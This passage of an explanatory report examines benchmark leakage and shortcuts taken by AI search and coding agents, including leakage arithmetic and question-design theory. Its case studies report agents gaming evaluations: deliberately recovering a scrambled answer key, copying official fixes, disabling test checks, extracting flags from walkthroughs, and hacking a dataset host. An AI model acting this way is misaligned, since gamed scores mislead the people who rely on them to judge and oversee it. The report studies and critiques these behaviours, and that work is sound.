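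In another case, an agent had to find the years in which an African author worked as a probation officer. It guessed that the question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a dataset record with the answer. But it had already found the same years in independent sources, so the leak may not have changed its answer. The next section covers deliberate searches like this one, including those by Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark.

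Finding a leaked answer doesn't guarantee that an agent will answer correctly. One agent found a bug report about the BrowseComp question it was answering, in which someone had corrected the spelling of a name in the benchmark's answer. The agent repeated the corrected spelling in its reasoning, but the grader marked its final answer wrong.

### From leakage rate to score drop

The effect of leaks on a score follows from splitting the test into two groups. Let q be the share of questions with a leak. Let L be the agent's accuracy on those questions and U its accuracy on the rest, with L′ and U′ the same accuracies after blocking. The two overall scores are

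S = qL + (1 − q)U

S′ = qL′ + (1 − q)U′

and the difference between them is

S − S′ = q(L − L′) + (1 − q)(U − U′)

If blocking doesn't affect the other questions, U equals U′ and the last term disappears. The score drop is then approximately the leakage rate multiplied by the fall in accuracy on the leaked questions. For Agents-A1, that is 11.2% × (91.6 − 46.5), or about 5.1 points, which matches the reported drop from 63.4 to 58.3.

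The approximation also works for the other four agents. It predicts drops of 0.5 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Pang and colleagues report 0.5), 0.2 for Apodex-mini (0.1 reported), 2.5 for XYZ-Aquila-mini (2.7 reported) and 0.6 for BigBang-V1 (0.6 reported).

Two full runs would not normally agree this closely, because chance alone can move a score on 1,266 questions by about a point. Pang and colleagues may have rerun only the leaked questions and kept their other results. If so, the calculation repeats their arithmetic and is not an independent test. The table also wouldn't show whether the safeguards hurt agents on other questions by blocking legitimate pages.

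For the Perplexity agents, the approximation gives an overall drop of about 0.5 points on HLE, based on a leakage rate of 3.4% and a 15-point fall on the leaked questions. Han and colleagues argue that a 3% leakage rate can decide rankings on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by only 2.2%. But leaks on 3% of questions would add three points only if the agent went from missing all of them to answering all of them correctly.

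Nobody reran the leaked MedMCQA questions with the leaks blocked, so how far the score would fall is unknown. If Tongyi Deep Research would have answered them as accurately as it answered the rest, at about 85%, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its score. If its accuracy on them would have been only 72%, its score on the whole test without search, the leaks added about 5.4 points.

Rerunning the same questions matters because leaked questions can be harder or easier than average. With the safeguards on, Agents-A1 scored 46.5% on its leaked questions and 58.3% overall, so its leaked questions were harder than average for it. Apodex-mini did better on its leaked questions than overall. Comparing each agent's leaked questions with its other questions in the original runs would give an estimated benefit from the leaks of 32 points for Agents-A1 and 17 for Apodex-mini, whereas the estimates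 from the reruns are 45 and 5 points.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, planted answers to avoid the side effects of blocking pages. They gave three small open models up to three versions of each question: one with no planted answer, one with a document containing the correct answer, and one with a matching document containing a wrong answer. Accuracy was 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. Scores therefore depend on the planted answer, but part of the gap comes from wrong answers misleading the models.

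Luo and Peng also found that leaks can hide differences between models. The larger of two Qwen models led the smaller by 5.0 points without planted answers but trailed it by 0.6 points when the correct answer was available to both, a difference too small to establish which was better. Because they planted an answer for every question, their results show how leaks can affect scores, but not how often leaks happen.

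### Why blocking often changes little

Blocking leaks can't lower a score by more than the leakage rate unless it also hurts the agent on other questions. The drop is usually well below that limit because agents still answer many of the leaked questions correctly without the leaks. Apodex-mini retrieved leaks on about 42 BrowseComp questions and answered 34 of them correctly, compared with 32 when the leaks were blocked. Agents-A1 lost far more. It retrieved leaks on about 142 questions, and its correct answers to them fell from 130 to 66 when the leaks were blocked.

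After leaked pages are blocked, an agent can still answer a leaked question correctly if it finds honest evidence, finds a copy that the blocklist missed, or already knows the answer. Prior knowledge can matter a lot. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search added at most two points, whether it found leaked answers or honest evidence.

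Pang and colleagues tested how well models could answer BrowseComp questions from memory by having them respond in a single turn without web or local file access. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions correctly. Open-weight models (models that anyone can download) built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. Agents-A1 is also built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so memory probably explains little of its 46.5% score on leaked questions after blocking.

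Pang and colleagues call this "internal leakage", but the test can't distinguish memorised test answers from ordinary knowledge. GPT-5.5 may have seen BrowseComp's answers in training, or it may know enough about the subjects to guess from the clues. The researchers attribute the result to models' increasingly broad knowledge. In either case, blocking websites wouldn't lower that part of the score.

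### Was Glasseek's audit the first?

Han and colleagues tested three agents on three full benchmarks, blocked the main source of leaks and published their logs. Wang and colleagues covered six benchmarks and checked their leak detector against human labels. Pang and colleagues' *Glasseek* came later than both studies, and more than a year after Han and colleagues' work. They describe it as the first systematic audit of test-set leakage in open-web agents, and it cites neither earlier study.

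*SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write literature surveys, uses a two-stage check for whether a system drew on the human-written survey that testers compare its work with. The check confirmed this in 93 of 197 surveys written by deep research agents (47%), and in 2 of 200 written by language models without an agent's tools.

*Glasseek* adds a comparison of several teams' agents on a test made for browsing. It reports each agent's accuracy on the leaked questions before and after blocking. The earlier studies don't give those figures in a table, and they are needed to calculate each agent's score drop.

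The researchers also had a stake in the result, because the five agents compete with their own model, Glasseeker-9B. Glasseeker-9B scored 61.6% on BrowseComp, below all five rivals before blocking. After blocking, Agents-A1 fell below it, from 63.4% to 58.3%. The table lists the same score for Glasseeker-9B before and after blocking, but no leakage rate. The measurements may still be right, but an outside team should repeat them.

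Other choices in how a test is run can affect scores more than leaks do. Glasseeker-9B could restart up to four times if it ran out of turns without answering. It scored 54.5% on its first attempt, and the restarts added 7.1 points, more than leaks added to any rival's score.

### Why rates differ between agents

Part of the difference comes from what an agent's search tool can reach. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2025, and these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspected that those agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Gemini Deep Research's 60% on MedQA a year later is consistent with this, because medical exam questions are also on many other sites.

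Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles. They report a leakage rate of 78% in the main text but 65% in the appendix. By either count, restricting a search tool to selected sources offers little protection when those sources include the material used to build the test.

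Training may also affect how often agents retrieve leaked answers. According to *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the search stage of Agents-A1's training rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, and penalised long or repetitive searches. The reward did not depend on where an answer came from, so an agent that found a leaked answer quickly would have scored well. Nobody has tested whether this explains Agents-A1's 11.2% leakage rate.

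The widest gap between models comes from programming tests. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes an audit of coding agents that had web access while fixing bugs in public software. The official fix for each bug was already online. Agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched it in 312 of 439 trials, and in 152 of those they cited the number of the bug report or proposed change that the task came from. Agents running Claude models fetched it in 4 of 445 trials. The researchers had relied on the prompt to keep the agents offline. They discarded every score from the runs with web access and replaced the prompt instruction with a network block.

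## When does an agent go looking for the answers on purpose?

Published logs contain few cases of a search agent deliberately looking for the answers to the test it is taking. In the best-documented cases, the agent did this only after a long, honest search had failed. Coding agents seem to look up existing solutions more readily, because testers usually take bugs from real projects, where someone has already published the fix.

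### From chance discovery to a search for the test

In the least deliberate case, an agent finds test material by accident through an ordinary query. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, searched for dog genome files and landed on a page with its own test question. An agent may also recognise from the question alone that it is probably taking a test, but not act on this. In the most deliberate case, it searches for the test to find the answers.

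Shao and colleagues use a related scale for how an agent engages with a shortcut. Engagement is passive if the agent comes across the information without looking for it and the information influences the result. It is active if the agent deliberately reads or searches for the information, and engineered if the agent builds something around the shortcut, such as a program that tries thousands of possible settings until it can predict the test. The scale has no level for recognition.

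Models may recognize tests fairly often. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from AI companies' own reports. By reading a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In roughly 9% of transcripts from a different evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in a test. None of these figures comes from a search test or shows what the model did when it suspected it was being tested.

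An agent can also look for an existing answer without realising it is being tested. A programmer who runs into a bug in public software will often check whether someone has already fixed it, and a coding agent may do the same for the same reason.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that on two of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and recovered the protected answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how this happened.

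Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes an agent made up of several models working together. An orchestrator with no tools of its own delegates all the research to subagents, which can search the web, read pages and run code.

On one of the two questions, the agent began by searching honestly, processing about 30 million tokens and using dozens of platforms and twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to examine the question itself. The question was so specific that the agent suspected someone had contrived it. It wrote "maybe this is a question from the GAIA benchmark dataset" (GAIA is another test for AI agents). It also considered that the question might have no answer, and that the real test was whether an AI would admit this.

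The agent then worked through a list of known benchmarks. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 GAIA questions, and eventually sent subagents to find BrowseComp and learn how its answers were protected. The answers are online in scrambled form, and everything needed to unscramble them was also public. The agent recovered the answers to all 1,266 questions.

The agent checked the recovered answer to one question with an ordinary web search before submitting it, and submitted the other recovered answer directly. The direct submission relied more clearly on the answer key, but the agent probably would not have made the check in the other run without the key, since it had used millions of tokens without finding the answer.

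Opus 4.6 tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed, for example because a site required a login or because it couldn't read the file it had found. In total, it tried this on 18 of 1,266 questions (about 1.4%) and succeeded on two. In four cases, searching for the benchmark completely replaced searching for the answer, and the agent never gave a usable reply, so the attempted shortcut may have lowered its score.

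These details all come from Anthropic's own account of its logs, and some retellings make the behaviour sound more regular than it was. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that agents began to recognise the test after processing about 30 million tokens, but according to The Decoder, that figure describes one case.

### What the published rates count

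The Decoder also reports that such cases made up 0.87% of runs with several agents and 0.24% with a single agent. Neither rate matches the two successful recoveries (0.16% of the questions) or the 18 attempts (1.4%).

According to the system card, Anthropic applied an improved cheating detector to its BrowseComp runs in March and flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent setup and three in the best single-agent one. Eleven out of 1,266 is 0.87%, and three is 0.24%, so the rates appear to cover every unintended solution the detector flagged, including answers that an agent found by chance. If the two recoveries are among the 11, the agent reached the other nine answers in some other way.

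The higher rate for the multi-agent setup is weak evidence that groups of agents are more prone to look for the answers on purpose. If both setups were equally prone, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to three about 6% of the time. Anthropic also describes the three single-agent cases as additional cases its earlier detector had missed, so the full single-agent count may be higher.

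Anthropic added the leaking sources to its blocklist and reran the 11 flagged questions. Opus 4.6 still answered eight correctly, and its multi-agent score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 multi-agent solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only five remained correct after the rerun. Opus 4.6 apparently needed the leaks less often, although 11 questions per model are too few to establish a difference.

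### What CAISI found in its own logs

In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its past coding and cybersecurity tests for cheating. It used a language model to check each transcript against a rubric that listed the known ways to cheat on that test and a general category for anything else. According to NIST, the model could add a separate flag when cheating had led directly to success. People then reviewed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported.

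Hamin and Edelman report the share of logs in which cheating produced a successful solution. These shares are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

| Test | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found solutions or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that it passed the tests | 0.2% |
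| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Looking up answers accounts for the Cybench cases and the 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Cybench has 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, and in each one the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions after a competition. CAISI found that GPT-5 had used these solutions successfully three times and OpenAI's o3 once. In one clearly deliberate case, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted the match.

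On SWE-bench Verified, o3 was the only model that CAISI caught solving a task by reading newer code, and it did so twice. In one transcript, it wrote that it was downloading the official change for "a lesson". The 0.1% rate appears to pool five models with 498 runs each. For o3 alone, the rate is 0.4%.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag from the wording or context of the puzzle, and some did so on most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. The low success rates therefore understate how often agents tried to take shortcuts, and partly reflect how good they were at it. NIST warns that cheating may become a larger threat if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. CAISI's logs are only slight evidence for this, because three lookups by GPT-5 and one by o3 are too few to show a trend,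 and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Copying a published fix

Shao and colleagues describe a clearer example of copying by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The task came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks drawn from real software projects. The agent had to add support to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, for importing records from a book database called ISBNdb. It downloaded the project's public repository, searched the history for the change that had added this feature, and copied the finished files, which were exactly the files its submission modified.

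The task's identifier made the lookup easier because it contained the reference number of the public change. The agent deliberately retrieved the solution, but nothing in the description suggests that it recognized or named the benchmark, or considered whether it was in a test.

In another run, on the Ansible project, the agent's working environment already contained the official fix and the hidden tests. The agent ran the hidden tests and confirmed that its files matched the official ones byte for byte.

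How often this happens is uncertain. Shao and colleagues confirmed a shortcut in 14 of 130 SWE-bench Pro runs (10.8%), but they had selected those runs because they looked suspicious, so the figure is not a general rate. Other audits also found copying:

- Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reports that Opus 4.8 at its highest setting found the published fix on the web in 57% of runs and took it from the bundled project history in another 9%.
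- ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) describes an analysis by Datacurve, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the fix from the bundled history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Most other models did not use it.

Cursor has its own coding model and Datacurve its own coding benchmark, so both have a stake in these results. Oddly, a sample chosen for looking suspicious produced a much lower rate than Cursor's audit of the same model. The agents may have had different levels of web access, or the audits may have used different definitions of copying.

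The environment can also reveal that a solution exists. Cursor describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test machine, but that copy was newer than the fix. An agent in this position can infer that someone has already solved the problem, even if it has never heard of the benchmark.

Instructions may strongly affect whether an agent looks for the answers. In the audit in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, where the prompt was meant to keep agents offline, Claude models almost never fetched the official fix. Opus 4.8 broke no explicit rule when it copied the OpenLibrary fix. One possible explanation is that Claude models usually obey stated limits but do not infer unstated ones. However, the audits used different tasks and settings, and the same prompt did not restrain the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

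Agents have also gone far beyond public pages. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Accounts of the motive differ. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

### Is looking up the answer cheating?

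Opus 4.6 found its answers on the web, where a search agent is supposed to look. The Decoder reports that Anthropic does not classify this behaviour as a security problem because it had set no limits on where the model could search, though the company does see it as a warning about how far an agent might go to finish a long and difficult task. On this view the fault lies with the test, because its answers could be recovered from the web that the agent was told to search. Shao and colleagues similarly note that an ordinary search can follow every rule and still make the score meaningless.

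Critics can point to what the agent wrote. It asked whether its question came from a benchmark, went through the candidate benchmarks and sent subagents to learn how the answers were protected. By then it was no longer researching the subject of the question. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe this as circumventing the measurement and distinguish it from training-data contamination, because the agent recovered the answer key during the test. The resulting score reflects both research ability and skill at exploiting the test.

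The excerpts that The Decoder prints support only part of the critics' case. They show that the agent suspected it was being tested, but not that it thought the tester would object to its using the answers. A student in an open-book exam also knows it is an exam and still consults the book. The scrambling is better evidence that the agent expected an objection, because to recover the answers it had to learn that the test's makers had tried to hide them.

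Some people consider those steps too weak to count. The flyingpenguin security blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects that the "encryption" was trivial because the key was in the same public file as the scrambled answers. It calls the method obfuscation, meant only to keep search engines from indexing the answers as plain text, and accuses Anthropic of presenting a simple step as code-breaking. It also points out that login requirements, which are real access controls, stopped six of the agent's attempts.

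The objection is convincing about the agent's skill. The agent did not have to break a code to recover the answers, so the case is poor evidence that it could break one. But the weak protection is little evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Puzzle books often print the solutions upside down, and a reader who turns the page around to read them knows they have stopped solving the puzzle, even though anyone could do it.

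The dispute matters little to someone who only wants a valid score, because the tester can discard the result whether or not the agent knew better. NIST adds that counting such solutions unfairly disadvantages models that follow the intent of the instructions. Judging the agent is harder. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 no rule against looking for the test, so the case can't show whether the model would have obeyed one.

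Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that in security tests, cheating and competence draw on the same capability, because these tests measure the ability to find weaknesses. They therefore want testers to isolate the answers properly instead of relying on the agent not to look for them. They also suggest planting hidden random values that an agent solving the task legitimately has no reason to read. If an agent reproduces one, the tester knows that it accessed something off limits and discards the score. They limit the argument to security and regard gaming a test in other fields as undesirable behaviour. BrowseComp falls somewhere between security tests and tests in other fields, since it measures the ability to find obscure information.

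It is also unclear whether any of this carries over to ordinary use. A real user's question has no answer key, so an agent can't recover one. It could still waste its time looking, as Opus 4.6 did in the four runs that ended without a usable answer. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a measure, the evaluation differential, that could help to settle this:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a behaviour occurs when a task looks like a test, and P_D is how often it occurs when the same task looks like ordinary use. If an agent searches for an answer key on 1.4% of questions presented as a test and on 0.2% of the same questions presented as a user's requests, the differential, P_T − P_D, is 1.2 percentage points. An average over both settings doesn't measure this difference. For example, a model that shows a behaviour in every test and never in ordinary use averages 50%, as does a model that shows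 it half the time in both, but their differentials are 100 and 0 percentage points.

Measuring the differential for BrowseComp would be difficult because the agent became suspicious of how specific the questions were. Rewriting them to sound like a user's requests would not remove that clue, and making them less specific would turn them into different questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks exist only as tests, which leaves nothing in ordinary use to compare them with.

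## Can an agent find the right answer without doing the intended search?

An agent can often find the right answer without doing the intended search, even when no copy of the answer has leaked. When a question has many clues, one may be enough to find the answer without the dozen searches the question seems to need. The model may also guess the answer before it searches. A blocklist doesn't prevent these shortcuts because they rely on ordinary web pages and the model's general knowledge.

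### An older problem in reading tests

Researchers encountered this problem before language models could search the web. HotpotQA, a reading test from 2018, has questions written to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues classified 100 of its questions in which a fact in one paragraph is supposed to lead the reader to the other, and found that only 27 needed both steps (*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, 2019).

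Another 26 questions could be answered from only part of their text. One asked which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company has only one founder, so a reader can ignore the shipbuilding clue. A further 35 were easy because the test supplied just ten paragraphs. If a question asks about an actress who starred in a certain film and held a government post, and only one of the ten paragraphs describes an actress who held such a post, a reader can ignore the film. Making the reader search all of Wikipedia may reduce this second weakness, since many actresses there fit the description, but it wouldn't make the Kaiser question harder.

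*MuSiQue* (2021) tried to prevent shortcuts by building long questions out of short ones, where each short question after the first contains the answer to an earlier one. This gives the question writer control over the intended chain of reasoning, but an agent on the open web can still find the final answer without following it.

### Candidates, conditions and identifying subsets

In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a general account of how this happens in web search. They write questions for training search agents and wanted to know why questions with a complicated structure can still be easy.

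In their notation, X is the candidate set, meaning everything that could be the answer, and C is the set of conditions in the question. For any subset P of the conditions,

Ans(P) = {x in X : x meets every condition in P}

Ans(P) is the list of candidates that satisfy every condition in P. Deng and colleagues assume that only the correct answer, y*, satisfies the full set of conditions C, so Ans(C) = {y*}. A smaller set P is an identifying subset if y* is also the only candidate that satisfies it, so that Ans(P) = {y*}. The other conditions then rule out no more candidates, and an agent that has verified P for a candidate has the right answer.

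### The cost of the cheapest route

To work out how much searching a question forces on an agent, Deng and colleagues imagine a solver that follows three rules:

- it can use a name or value in a query only if the question or an earlier result supplied it;
- it answers only when the evidence it has retrieved verifies an identifying subset;
- it has no prior knowledge about the particular question.

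A route for P is a series of queries that this solver could issue and that ends with evidence for every condition in P. Q(P) is the number of retrieval calls in the shortest such route. D is the lowest average number of calls that any solver of this kind can achieve in its successful runs. The lower bound is

D ≥ Q* ≥ min max{M(P), dep(P)}

where Q* is the smallest Q(P) among all identifying subsets, and the minimum on the right also covers all identifying subsets. M(P) is the number of calls needed to collect the evidence if the solver knew every name from the start. dep(P) is the length of the longest unavoidable chain of searches in which each search needs something that the previous one returned.

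A solver that doesn't guess needs, on average over its successful runs, at least as many calls as the shortest route to any identifying subset. A successful run ends with evidence for some identifying subset, and the solver was able to issue every query in the run. The run is therefore a route for that subset and contains at least Q* calls, so the average over successful runs is also at least Q*. The bound on the right-hand side holds because a route has to collect all the evidence, which takes at least M(P) calls, and can't be shorter than any chain of searches it contains.

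The bound implies that once a question has a unique answer, its writer can't make the shortest route to that answer longer by adding another clue. Every subset of clues that identified the answer before still does, so the extra clue either leaves the shortest route's length unchanged or opens a shorter one.

A low Q* doesn't guarantee an easy question, since an agent may search for a long time before it happens to find the shortcut. D also counts only successful runs, so a solver that rarely succeeds with a lucky query can still appear to require little effort.

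### A question with five conditions

Take an invented question:

"A small museum stands in the town where the designer of a wooden lighthouse on a Baltic island was born. It opened within ten years of the lighthouse's first lighting, and its founder was a schoolteacher. It displays the bell of a wrecked ferry and owns the world's largest collection of glass fishing floats. What is it called?"

The candidate set is all the world's museums. Suppose the conditions narrow it down like this:

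| Condition | Museums that meet it |
|---|---|
| c₁: stands in the designer's birthplace | 6 |
| c₂: opened within ten years of the first lighting | 1,500 |
| c₃: has a schoolteacher as its founder | 2,000 |
| c₄: displays the bell of a wrecked ferry | 40 |
| c₅: owns the largest collection of glass floats | 1 |

Suppose also that only one museum meets c₁, c₂ and c₃ together. The writer intends the agent to make five searches:

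1. Search for wooden lighthouses on Baltic islands, which gives the lighthouse's name.
2. Search for the lighthouse, which gives its designer and the year of its first lighting.
3. Search for the designer, which gives the town.
4. Search for museums in the town, which gives six names.
5. Search for the right museum, which gives its opening date and founder.

The pages about the lighthouse, the designer and the museum contain all the evidence for c₁, c₂ and c₃, so M is 3. But each search requires a name from the previous one, so dep is 5, and the shortest route for these three conditions takes five calls. An agent that looks up the wrong museum first will need more.

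If the agent searches for "museum world's largest collection of glass fishing floats" and the first result is the museum's own page, then c₅ alone is an identifying subset, and one query verifies it. Q* is therefore 1, even though the question still has five conditions.

The writer could replace c₅ with "owns a collection of fishing gear", which fits hundreds of museums, but that may not be enough. If only one of the 40 museums with a ferry bell was founded by a schoolteacher, c₃ and c₄ together would still identify it, and a single page about ferry wrecks might mention both. Five conditions form 31 non-empty subsets, and a writer who checks only the intended chain has checked one of them.

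### Four ways a short route arises

Deng and colleagues name four risks and illustrate each with a real question that an agent was working on.

A single page may cover several clues. An agent had to name a Pacific holding company that grew out of early-1900s business ventures in Apia, Samoa, started by someone who had made a career in hospitality. Its first query combined these clues, and one search result named Grey Investment Group and described its tourism and hospitality business. The evidence for the question's several conditions is in one place, which lowers M(P).

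A clue may also be so distinctive that it points to the answer by itself. The answer to another question was a year that had to satisfy four conditions, involving a refugee convention, a United Nations agency, an American television broadcast and a grappling match in South America. The agent searched for only one of these, the first regular colour programming on a US network. The results pointed to June 1951, and the agent treated 1951 as the main candidate while it checked the other conditions. The refugee convention would have worked as well, since people commonly call it the 1951 Refugee Convention.

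An agent can search directly for names, numbers and quotations that appear in the question. One question described a forestry union leader in western Canada through many hints, including a city whose name comes from an Indigenous word for grizzly bear and his remark that people in the province want to work, not protest. In its second round, the agent searched for that phrase in quotation marks, along with the union's initials and the city of Kelowna, and found Jack Munro. It had already worked out the city, but the near-verbatim quotation made most of the other hints unnecessary. In the museum question, giving the lighthouse's name would cut the intended chain from five searches to four.

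In the remaining case, the model already suspected the answer. The question asked about a legendary queen who died in the aftermath of a naval battle, in a conflict that began when a Roman conqueror crossed a boundary river. The model proposed Cleopatra before its first search and included her name in a later query. Such prior knowledge lets a real agent beat the bound, but it doesn't lower Q*, because the imagined solver lacks it.

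FORT, Deng and colleagues' proposed method for writing training questions, is designed to remove all four risks. It favors obscure subjects, combines facts from different sources, leaves out names, and replaces exact values with ranges, so that "1863" becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong agent then attempts each draft question. If it succeeds with fewer than 30 retrieval calls, the draft goes back for one revision.

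Making clues vaguer can give a question a second correct answer. Human raters examined 50 of the drafts that FORT had successfully revised because they were too easy. They judged that 96% had a unique answer before the revision and 92% after it, a difference of only two questions. An agent that finds a valid alternative answer to one of those questions is marked wrong, even though it did the search.

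### How early does the answer appear?

Nobody can list every candidate on the open web, so Deng and colleagues can't calculate Ans(P) or Q* for real questions. They look for signs of short routes in trajectories instead, using three measures:

- solving cost, the number of retrieval calls;
- answer hit time, the first round in which the correct answer appears, whether in a retrieved page or in the model's own text;
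- answer before evidence, which records whether the model names the correct answer before any retrieved text contains it.

They applied these to *OpenSeeker* (2026), a set of 11,700 synthetic training examples for search agents that an academic team released openly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 200 of its questions. In successful runs, the answer appeared by round 2.5 on average, even though those runs averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, which makes the questions look hard. In 20.0% of successful runs, the model produced the answer before finding evidence.

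The two averages are in different units, because an agent can make several calls in one round, so comparing them doesn't show that about 95% of the searching was unnecessary. The answer may also first appear in a long list of names, where the agent has no reason to pick it out, and later calls may be needed to confirm it. Deng and colleagues found only a modest correlation, of 0.31 to 0.36, between how late the answer appears and the length of the chain of dependent searches before it.

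The numbers also depend on the agent. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-397B, the same OpenSeeker questions took 84.7 calls and the answer appeared around round 9.3, but the model named it before finding evidence in 31.9% of successful runs. The results for all seven question sets with that model were:

| Question set | Round when answer appears | Retrieval calls | Named before evidence | Answered correctly |
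|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.6% | 99.0% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% | 94.0% |
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3% | 49.5% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% | 59.5% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |

The clearest contrast is between DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K. Their questions took almost the same number of calls, so a count of searches would have made them look equally demanding, but the answer appeared in round 15.5 for one and round 3.4 for the other. FORT's lead is less surprising, because the same team designed both the questions and the measures.

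The measure of early naming seems sound. Three annotators read 200 trajectories without knowing how the program had classified them. They confirmed early naming in 89% of the runs it had flagged and found it in 3% of the others. Correcting for these errors would barely change OpenSeeker's 20.0%, because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. However, the measure covers only successful runs, so it can't show how often an early guess leads an agent to a wrong final answer.

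Short routes may also make questions less useful for training. Deng and colleagues trained the same model separately on 3,000 trajectories from the six older sets and 3,000 from FORT, chosen so that both groups averaged 100 retrieval calls. The answer appeared later in the FORT trajectories, at round 18.9 on average, compared with 10.7 in the others. The model scored 63.9% on BrowseComp after training on FORT and 60.7% after training on the older sets. This gap is weak evidence at best, because chance can move a BrowseComp score by about a point and two training runs can differ for other reasons.

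### Do agents search, or check what they already know?

*LiveBrowseComp* hypothesizes that much of what looks like searching on familiar tests is an agent guessing the answer from memory and using the web to confirm it. The paper calls this intrinsic knowledge dependence and tests for it in three ways.

Six recent models answered BrowseComp questions from memory, without tools. Each model had four attempts at each question, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5%, and the lowest score was 20.4%. Allowing four attempts raises these scores, but GPT-5.5's 28% in *Glasseek*'s test without retrieval also suggests substantial prior knowledge. On older tests, models can answer an even larger share of questions without retrieval. *CMASS* (2026) reports that a model called Sol answered 89.7% of HotpotQA questions without retrieval and 94.6% with it. None of these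 results can separate memorised questions from wider knowledge.

Next, the researchers let the agents search but removed every document that supported the right answer. They did this with BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed library of documents, so the agents could find only irrelevant and misleading ones. Every model did worse than it had with no tools. The average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own hypotheses, and go wrong when they can't confirm them.

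The result has other possible explanations. A careful agent should hesitate when it finds no support for a guess, and the solver that Deng and colleagues imagine would score zero here because it never answers without evidence. The prompt for the memory test told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect caution. If the agents had trusted their memories, they would have kept the remembered answers and lost fewer points.

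The third test traced where each query came from. More than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. This is better evidence that the models tend to guess first, but it doesn't show that the guesses came from memory alone, because an agent can also infer a new name from pages it has read.

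*LiveBrowseComp* is designed to prevent agents from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the test was built, such as a minor film release or a newly disclosed software flaw. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract describes a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the results table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6.

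To check that the new questions weren't simply harder, the researchers had people attempt both tests using only web search. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that the tests are about equally hard for people, but weaker evidence that they would be equally hard for an agent with no prior knowledge, because all the agents used one search service, which may index recent and obscure pages poorly. Leaked BrowseComp answers could also explain a little of the gap in agents' scores, but probably not much, since blocking leaks in *Glasseek* lowered agents' scores by about five points at most.

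The eleven models rank in a broadly similar order on BrowseComp and *LiveBrowseComp*, with a rank correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. The clearest exception is DeepSeek v3.2, which came last on BrowseComp and sixth on *LiveBrowseComp*. The abstract also states that earlier rankings "no longer reliably predict performance", which goes further than these data support.

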